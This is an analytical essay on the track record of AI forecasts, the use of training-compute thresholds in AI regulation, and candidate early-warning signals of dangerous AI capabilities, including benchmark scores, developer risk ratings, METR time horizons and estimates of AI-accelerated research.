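Fast growth makes levels harder to predict, but it also turns a given error in level into a smaller error in time. An error of half an order of magnitude shifts the date a quantity reaches a given level by ten months if the quantity grows fourfold a year, but by about seven years if it grows 1.18-fold a year, the rate for the fastest public supercomputer. In the earlier example, the quantity would reach 1,000 times its present value in about five years, with a standard error of a year and a half.

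Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* forecast that effective compute would grow about tenfold a year, with compute and algorithms each contributing about half an order of magnitude. According to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, an audit found this pace "roughly supported", with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend. A single model can therefore look about six months early or late even if the trend is right.

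This calculation requires a known threshold, which forecasters often lack, as the spread of Cotra's anchors showed. A yes-or-no question with a deadline also doesn't measure how far off a forecaster's expected date was. A forecaster who expected Olympiad gold in August 2025 and one who expected it in 2060 would both have been wrong about July 2025, and we can't tell from the superforecasters' low probability for July which mistake they made.

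Effects on the world usually require several things to go right, as with Ford's taxis. Suppose a forecaster gives each of four necessary steps an 80% chance, provided the earlier ones succeed. The chance that all four succeed is then 41%. If the true figure for each step is 70%, the chance is only 24%, so an error of ten points at each step leads to an error of 17 points in the overall forecast.

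Solar power followed this pattern. Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* reports that costs fell faster than experts had forecast, while adoption lagged because of politics and opposition from established energy companies. AI revenue has been easier to forecast than driverless taxis, perhaps because forecasters could extend the revenue trend without estimating each step that produced it.

### Predicting a task from scale

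Research on scaling laws tests the link between inputs and outputs most directly. A scaling law is a formula that describes how performance changes with compute, data or model size, estimated from smaller or earlier models. These formulas predict pretraining loss well, but scores on particular tasks are harder to predict.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, got worse with scale, moved up and down, or showed no clear trend. Results also depended on how the experiment was set up. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed the apparent ranking of two training datasets. Three of the ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies had visibly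 different trends in each. Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those of 2026, and in one case there seemed to be no trend only because the models were too similar.

Other results are more encouraging, within limits. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used models trained with less compute to predict how often a model trained with more would solve benchmark problems. The forecasts were useful if the smaller training runs used at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examined two families of open models whose members differed mainly in compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, over about four orders of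 magnitude. This relationship may be less reliable across generations of models, because developers also change algorithms and data.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, allowed for such changes by estimating the score the best models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted an S-curve to the 98th percentile of scores on each of six benchmarks, using thousands of models. With 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could expect to reach about 54% on the hardest MATH problems. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve.

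That is good evidence that the relationship between compute and scores can be stable, but a weak test of forecasting. Each curve had to hold for only the next three months, and Zhang and colleagues checked it only at levels of compute that earlier models had already reached. A constant that ignored compute had an average calibration error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve.

Better methods may remove some of the remaining error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that averages over many tasks follow smooth curves even when single tasks do not. It introduces a neural network that uses a model's loss on individual tokens instead of one average, and predicts accuracy on 66 tasks 44% better than logistic scaling laws. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes research in which pretraining loss corresponded closely to ability, even across different model designs, as long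 as the training data stayed the same. Companies could use both findings on their own models, but outsiders usually lack the detailed losses, and competing companies train on different data.

Scaling laws are least useful for tasks that no model can do yet. Epoch AI argued in *AI in 2030* that performance tends to improve predictably once a task starts to respond to scale, but warned that it could not forecast tasks that had not yet responded. One of its examples was proving a substantive new theorem without human help. About a year later, AI was proving such theorems in large numbers.

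### Other explanations

Some of the difference between input and output errors may come from the choice of examples, which include the first Metaculus tournament's many questions on public supercomputers and famous failed promises like Ford's. This makes any average over the table doubtful, but it can't explain large errors on well-chosen quantities such as the cost of a training run.

Vague definitions affect forecasts of outputs more than forecasts of inputs. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than always answering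 50%. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework, so nobody could score that question.

The weapons forecast was wrong partly because a model could be rated "high" in two ways. Many respondents argued that models would not help experts invent new threats. But a model also qualified if it gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and respondents underestimated how soon that would happen.

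Secrecy makes input forecasts harder to make and to score. Of the 27 closed systems in Costa's sample, 19 had no public estimate of training compute, including every one from 2026. All 35 open models had an estimate, but none had a METR time horizon. Only seven of the 62 systems had both, too few to learn reliably how one depends on the other. Secrecy can explain why outsiders started from outdated figures for training runs, but it explains the errors on capex less well, because the cloud companies publish their spending every quarter.

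Forecasters may also be reluctant to predict very fast growth. Gambhir, a researcher, told Quartz that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs within ten years, even though solar power costs had already fallen that fast. AI forecasts partly fit this explanation. The Metaculus professionals expected 1.5-fold annual growth for public supercomputers to continue, while the superforecasters expected growth in training costs, which had been much faster, to nearly stop.

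Fear of ridicule can't be the whole explanation, though. The superforecasters, who competed on accuracy, overestimated progress in carbon capture and green hydrogen. Meng and colleagues found that both experts and statistical models, which fear of ridicule can't affect, underestimated progress in almost all the energy technologies examined.

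## Training compute as a warning signal

Laws in the European Union, California and New York already use training compute as a warning signal. The amount used to train a model helps determine whether its developer must meet extra safety requirements. This works only if training compute still helps predict what a model can do.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can work out training compute before a run begins. For a language model that uses all its parameters on every token, the usual estimate is

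Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI lists. Someone who knows the hardware can instead multiply the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the length of the run. Both methods give an estimate months before there is a model to test. This lets the EU's AI Act require a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

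Training compute also used to correlate closely with ability. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of some models whose developers had not disclosed it, using only the models' benchmark scores. For models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, usually close enough to get the order of magnitude right. But it did not use the method on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores may depend on training compute in a different way.

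### The legal thresholds

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Evaluations, adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
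| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | A public report on each new model and, for large developers, a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | A safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours, for large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists the duties this places on developers. The Commission can also put a model below this threshold in the same class because of its abilities or reach. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests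 for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

The heaviest duties in the two state laws apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's threshold includes compute used for later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay below it by splitting one large run into stages.

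### How many models will cross?

The number of AI models above a fixed training-compute threshold rises as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the total number of these models released by the end of each year. The table shows its median forecasts with 90% intervals.

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
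| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

They expected the total compute available for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In those years, each tenfold range of model size received about ten times as much total compute as the range below it, so each range contained about the same number of models.

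In their forecast, roughly 15 new models a year fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, and about 15 more fall within the next factor of ten down. The number of new models crossing a fixed threshold each year is therefore about 15 for each order of magnitude between the threshold and the largest run. About 30 new models a year will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP if the largest run is near 10²⁷ FLOP, and about 45 will if it is near 10²⁸.

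Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from investment in the largest training run instead and reached similar numbers for the near future. It projected about ten models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80. Its median scenario has 235 by 2030. Both forecasts rely on the same database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

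By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which was already within the range Kumar and Manning forecast for the end of that year. It listed another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't rule out. Only nine of the 33 had what Epoch AI considers a high-precision estimate.

The forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute look too high, though nobody can score them properly. In mid-2025 the known models above that threshold were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and, possibly, Claude Opus 4. Those three would match the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for December. Anthropic then disclosed that most of its 2026 models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. For the count to reach 24 by the end of 2026, other developers would need to have trained many models above the threshold, mostly without disclosing it.

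The assumption that 40% of compute trains released models may be the weak point. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train. Most of the rest presumably paid for experiments and for models that were smaller or never released.

### Did a larger run come before better models?

Training compute mostly failed to signal gains in AI capabilities in 2025. The AI Futures Project estimated that no leading company carried out a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February. Yet in roughly a year, the best scores rose by about 39 points on FrontierMath and about 48 on OSWorld, so a regulator waiting for a new compute record would have had no warning of either gain.

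The AI Futures Project acknowledged that the estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would mean Grok 4 used eight times as much. But Epoch AI also thinks the two models cost similar amounts to train, which suggests that its GPT-4.5 figure is too low.

The same pattern holds over a longer period. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The fivefold yearly trend for the largest runs implies growth of about 56-fold over that period. Different models often set the compute and ability records. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out, for example, that Grok 4 was larger than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 but not markedly better.

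A limited supply of chips was part of the reason. A researcher at Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 graphics chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. Using about half of the company's chips for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

There are only guesses about the largest training run for 2026. Epoch AI's summary of its findings still lists Grok 4's as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *My picture of the present in AI* first suggested about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, based on the company's total compute, and later lowered this to perhaps 5 × 10²⁶. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov puts the largest run at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and thinks it was probably for Claude Mythos 5.

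A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* gives a way to estimate training compute from a data center's power draw. A data center drawing 300 megawatts can run about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Running at 40% of that speed for three months, the chips would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. They would perform about half as many with 16-bit numbers, though the legal thresholds count both kinds of operation equally.

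This method shows what a company could have done with its chips. Anthropic's disclosure is a reason to be wary of it. Epoch AI had guessed 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took to train. But the disclosure doesn't rule out a run of 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos, so the best estimate for the largest training run of 2026 is 5 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

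Even training compute at the top of that range would not have been unusual. If compute had grown five-fold a year from Grok 4, released in July 2025, it would have reached about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. But the model's abilities were well above trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from Anthropic's charts that it scored about eight points higher on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to its researchers' work and kept the details secret.

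Model size probably still matters. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment, argues that the first models that were notably larger than GPT-4 and trained with all the current methods appeared only in late 2025, and were probably Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. If so, some of the rapid progress of 2026 came from extra compute that developers had finally learned to use well. A new record for training compute would then be a real warning, but it could come a year or more before the abilities it made possible.

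### What the total leaves out

Reinforcement learning broke the old relationship between training compute and performance by making training after pretraining much more valuable. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could use the new reasoning methods to get the same performance with only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training, cutting the total about ninefold.

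This gap may not last. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for later training can grow tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining compute after eight months, and further growth would noticeably raise the total. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI's next flagship model after GPT-5 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

Compute used at run time is a more lasting problem, because the training total doesn't include it. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and keep the best. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem used up to 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or as much as 100 years of work by a single agent. The same model answering one question at a time would be far less likely to solve a famous open problem, even though its training compute would be the same. When a regulator applies the threshold,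 nobody knows how much compute users will later use to run the model.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a stronger model's outputs, makes it unclear whose compute to count. The EU's rules include compute used to generate synthetic training data. They are less clear about whether the compute used to train the stronger model also counts toward the small model's total. If it does, a very small model could exceed the threshold. If it doesn't, a developer can train one large model, never release it, and sell small copies that are almost as good. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

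Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pretraining compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), yet it can add a dangerous skill or remove a safeguard. Because fine-tuning adds so little to total compute, a threshold on that total is unlikely to detect these changes.

### When a smaller model catches up

Better algorithms erode a fixed threshold even if nobody is trying to avoid it. Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and the compute needed for it falls by a factor of r each year. The time until a model trained with 10²⁵ can match it is

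Years = log 10 ÷ log r

If the training compute needed for the ability falls threefold each year, a model below the EU threshold could have it 2.1 years after it first appeared. If it first appeared in February 2025, that would be possible from about March 2027.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Date, starting from February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40 months | June 2028 |
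| 3-fold | 25 months | March 2027 |
| 10-fold | 12 months | February 2026 |
| 16-fold | 10 months | December 2025 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | September 2025 |

The last two rows use MIRI's estimates for developers catching up with an ability that others already have, which is the situation here. If these estimates are right, an ability that recently took 10²⁶ FLOP to train will take 10²⁵ FLOP less than a year later.

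To keep covering models with the same abilities, a regulator would have to lower the threshold every year. Dividing the EU's 2023 threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by three each year would bring it to about 4 × 10²³ by the end of 2026. Epoch AI had counted at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP by May 2025, so a threshold that kept up with algorithmic progress would probably apply to hundreds of models, many of them from small companies.

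France and Germany, however, have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). By April it had not committed to a new threshold, although experts and governments had asked for one and tens more models were about to cross the existing one. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) called the existing threshold outdated. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to follow the newest models, but much less sense if the aim is to control a fixed danger, such as help with making a biological weapon.

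### The dispute over compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute should be used as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, not as the sole basis for deciding what safeguards a model needs. On this view, it is tolerable for a harmless model to exceed the threshold, because its developer only has to run some tests to show that it is harmless. Compute is also easier to quantify than most alternatives, and its cost keeps small developers below the threshold.

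Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. She proposed thresholds that adjust as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), by Pistillo and Villalobos, replies to critics that compute is attractive mainly as an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, and that better legal drafting can close many of the gaps. California's rule on fine-tuning supports their argument. The gap left by run-time compute is harder to close. A law could convert run-time compute into equivalent training compute, but Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that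 the conversion rate could differ from task to task.

The evidence since 2024 supports Hooker on using compute to choose which models to scrutinise. The filter can tolerate harmless models above the threshold, but it fails if dangerous ones fall below it, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and Koessler's case holds up better for identifying companies, because only a few can afford a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and those few have also produced most of the strongest smaller models. Part of California's law already uses compute to identify companies, since a large developer must publish a safety framework if even one of its models is above the threshold. Whether it must also report on each new model still depends on that model's own compute.

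Kumar and Manning examined a moving threshold that would cover every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. It would keep the regulator's workload steady at about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, but the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Anthropic then disclosed a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 1.3 × 10²⁶, and most of the company's 2026 models would no longer be covered, even though they would be no safer than before.

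Effective compute, another alternative that Heim and Koessler discuss, would correct for better algorithms, but researchers disagree about how fast algorithms improve. After two years, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, and to 10²⁴ FLOP if it grew tenfold. A developer whose model fell between those two figures would have good reason to challenge the threshold in court. Testing models directly avoids the need to estimate the rate of progress, and developers' own capability thresholds already rely on such tests, but developers can't run them until a model exists.

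## Capability tests, incidents and other warning signals

Training compute gave almost no warning of the gains of 2025, so it makes sense to look for signals more closely tied to dangerous abilities, such as test scores, developers' safety ratings and reports of harm. A useful signal is public early enough for someone to act on it before the ability arrives, and it rarely gives false alarms. It also stays informative when models near the top of the scale or developers have a reason to influence it.

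### A virology test and a laboratory trial

The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to work out what went wrong in a virology experiment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

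The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team.

A model's high score on a capability test is weak evidence of what a beginner can do with its help in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run from June to August 2025, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that represent the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers switched off. After 39 four-hour sessions, 5.2% of the people with AI had finished the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

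Those percentages represent four and five people, so the trial can't rule out a real effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the interval again included no effect. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

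Forecasters had expected much more. In Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 77 people predicted the trial's results, and their median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would succeed. Virologists were the furthest off, at 40%, and superforecasters were the closest, at 16%. Experts therefore expected AI to reach the test score far later than it did, but expected it to give novices practical help too soon, although the two forecasts came from different panels.

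The panel that forecast the trial also put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. By then o3 had matched the top virologists, and experts in the earlier study had said the risk would be 1.5% if a model did that. The two studies define an outbreak slightly differently, but experts seem to have reacted less strongly to the score than they had said they would.

Anyone who treated the virology score as an alarm in spring 2025 would have acted on an ability that novices did not show in that summer's trial. The alarm may have been early rather than false. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The trial was also slow to provide a warning signal. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then developers had released stronger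 models.

### Developers' own ratings

When the AI Digest survey closed on 20 January 2025, its median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its weapons risk rating from medium to high that year. Five weeks later, in the safety report for its deep research tool, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. In June, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach the high level. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent and, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card*, treated it as the first model to reach that level.

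Anthropic gave similar notice when it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, saying that its next models might need stronger protection. It applied that protection, which it calls ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 on 22 May (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The public therefore had nearly five months' warning from OpenAI and about three from Anthropic, which was better warning than forecasters or compute figures provided.

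These warnings were good partly because each company was warning about its own decision. OpenAI runs its danger tests while a model is still in training, so its staff see results that outsiders don't.

The ratings, however, are decisions based only partly on measurements. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the new protections, and reserved the right to remove them. Based on the laboratory trial, both companies probably acted before they had to. Acting early had few drawbacks for them beyond the engineering work and filters that sometimes block legitimate requests.

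OpenAI's other ratings were less useful as forecasting targets. It rated deep research medium in both cybersecurity and autonomy, so two of the increases respondents had been asked to forecast for the year had already happened by 25 February. According to Epoch AI, respondents also gave a 40% chance that the persuasion rating would rise, but OpenAI later dropped that category. A developer that runs its own tests can change the levels, the tests or what it announces.

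### Hacking tests and the attacks of 2026

Scores on hacking tests rose well before AI-assisted attacks did. The best result on Cybench went from 35% to 82% during 2025, faster than the AI Digest's respondents expected. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The lead time from the end of 2025 to September 2026 was about nine months.

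Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). That is at least seven times the daily rate. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count also depends on how many victims notice and report a breach.

A forecaster with only the test scores could have predicted the direction but not the month or the scale. The British agency found nothing new in the attackers' methods, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. The attackers relied on cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The attacks depended more on which models criminals could obtain and afford than on what the best model could do, which is what Cybench measures.

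Hacking tests also become less reliable as models gain tools. In most of these tests, the model has to find a secret string of text in a deliberately vulnerable system. OpenAI found that deep research, which can browse the web, sometimes came across published solutions, and that partial hints were harder to detect than copied answers. By August 2026, OpenAI was treating updated versions of its GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity as well as in biology and chemistry.

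On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). None of the evidence above pointed to this discovery. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and saw no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

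The cryptographic puzzles in hacking tests have deliberately planted flaws, so a high score can't show whether a model will find a flaw that nobody knows about. The proofs of famous conjectures were a better hint, because breaking a cipher mathematically is the same kind of research problem. OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes result 88 days earlier. The only official hint came on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards.

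The companies' own tests still gave a valuable warning of a different event, the first criminal use of these weaknesses. Both companies told the US government before the public and moved their own switch to the newer standards forward to the first half of 2027.

### The time-horizon trend

METR's time horizon is the most closely watched sign that AI may be able to automate AI research. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group pays skilled people to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on every task and fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

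In its first long-run estimate, in March 2025, METR put the doubling time of the time horizon at seven months, but noted that progress might have sped up. Later estimates were closer to four months. The table extends both rates from GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025.

| | April 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 5 hours | 10 hours |
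| Doubling every four months | 9 hours | 31 hours |
| METR's results | At least 16 hours | About 40 hours |

The last figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. After 15 months, the slow trend's forecast was too low by a factof about four, and the fast trend's by a factor of 1.3. METR changed its tasks twice in this period, so the comparison is approximate. Even so, few AI output forecasts have been as accurate as the fast trend over 15 months.

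METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the present growth rate, such an error would shift the date when models reach a given horizon by about four months.

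A tenfold increase in time horizon is also harder at some points on the scale than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model family's progress would appear to speed up in the 2-to-30-minute range even if its ability grew steadily.

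Saturation is the most serious limit. METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, but *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reported that the newest models already failed few of the tasks. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks but warned that these capabilities had become harder to test.

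The update also included work that software can't grade, and the models did badly on it. METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations the models designed useful, and the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A time horizon of a week refers to self-contained tasks with clear success criteria that would take a newcomer to the project a week, but much of a researcher's week is spent on other kinds of work.

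No one knows what time horizon would be dangerous. One of the AI Futures Project's models implies that matching the pace of *AI 2027* would take a time horizon of three working weeks by the end of 2026, while another implies a horizon of about a year.

### How much research AI is doing

Only AI companies have the data for more direct measures of automated research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and a small change in what counts as leading a project could change it a lot.

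If the share follows an S-shaped curve through those two points, it will pass 90% by February 2027, but two points aren't enough to show that it follows one. The remaining tasks may also be the ones that need the most judgment, and METR's tests suggest that such tasks will be slower to automate.

The overall pace of progress is a better guide to consequences. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff eleven weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95%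 interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4.

A doubled pace implies a much larger change inside the company, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows. Effective compute grows through more training compute, at a rate c, and through better algorithms, at a rate a. If the total rate doubles while c stays the same, then

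Speedup of algorithmic progress = (2(c + a) − c) ÷ a = 2 + c ÷ a

Algorithms would then have to improve 3 times as fast if compute and algorithms contributed equally before, and 2.5 times as fast if algorithms contributed twice as much. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a four- to ninefold speedup. She then raises this to perhaps tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

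In this model, researchers' productivity changes long before the overall pace does, so it should give an earlier warning, but it is much harder to measure. METR's trial with programmers showed that people misjudge how much AI helps them. Cotra's calculation also depends on a guess about how much experiments matter.

The overall pace of progress gave hardly any warning. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. METR needed a year of scores to estimate the rate. When METR published its estimate on 5 November, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" it.

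Wording matters when a measurement falls close to a threshold. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that report had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible, but it was less informative than "about two" would have been. Outsiders can't determine whether the speedup had reached a factor of two, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

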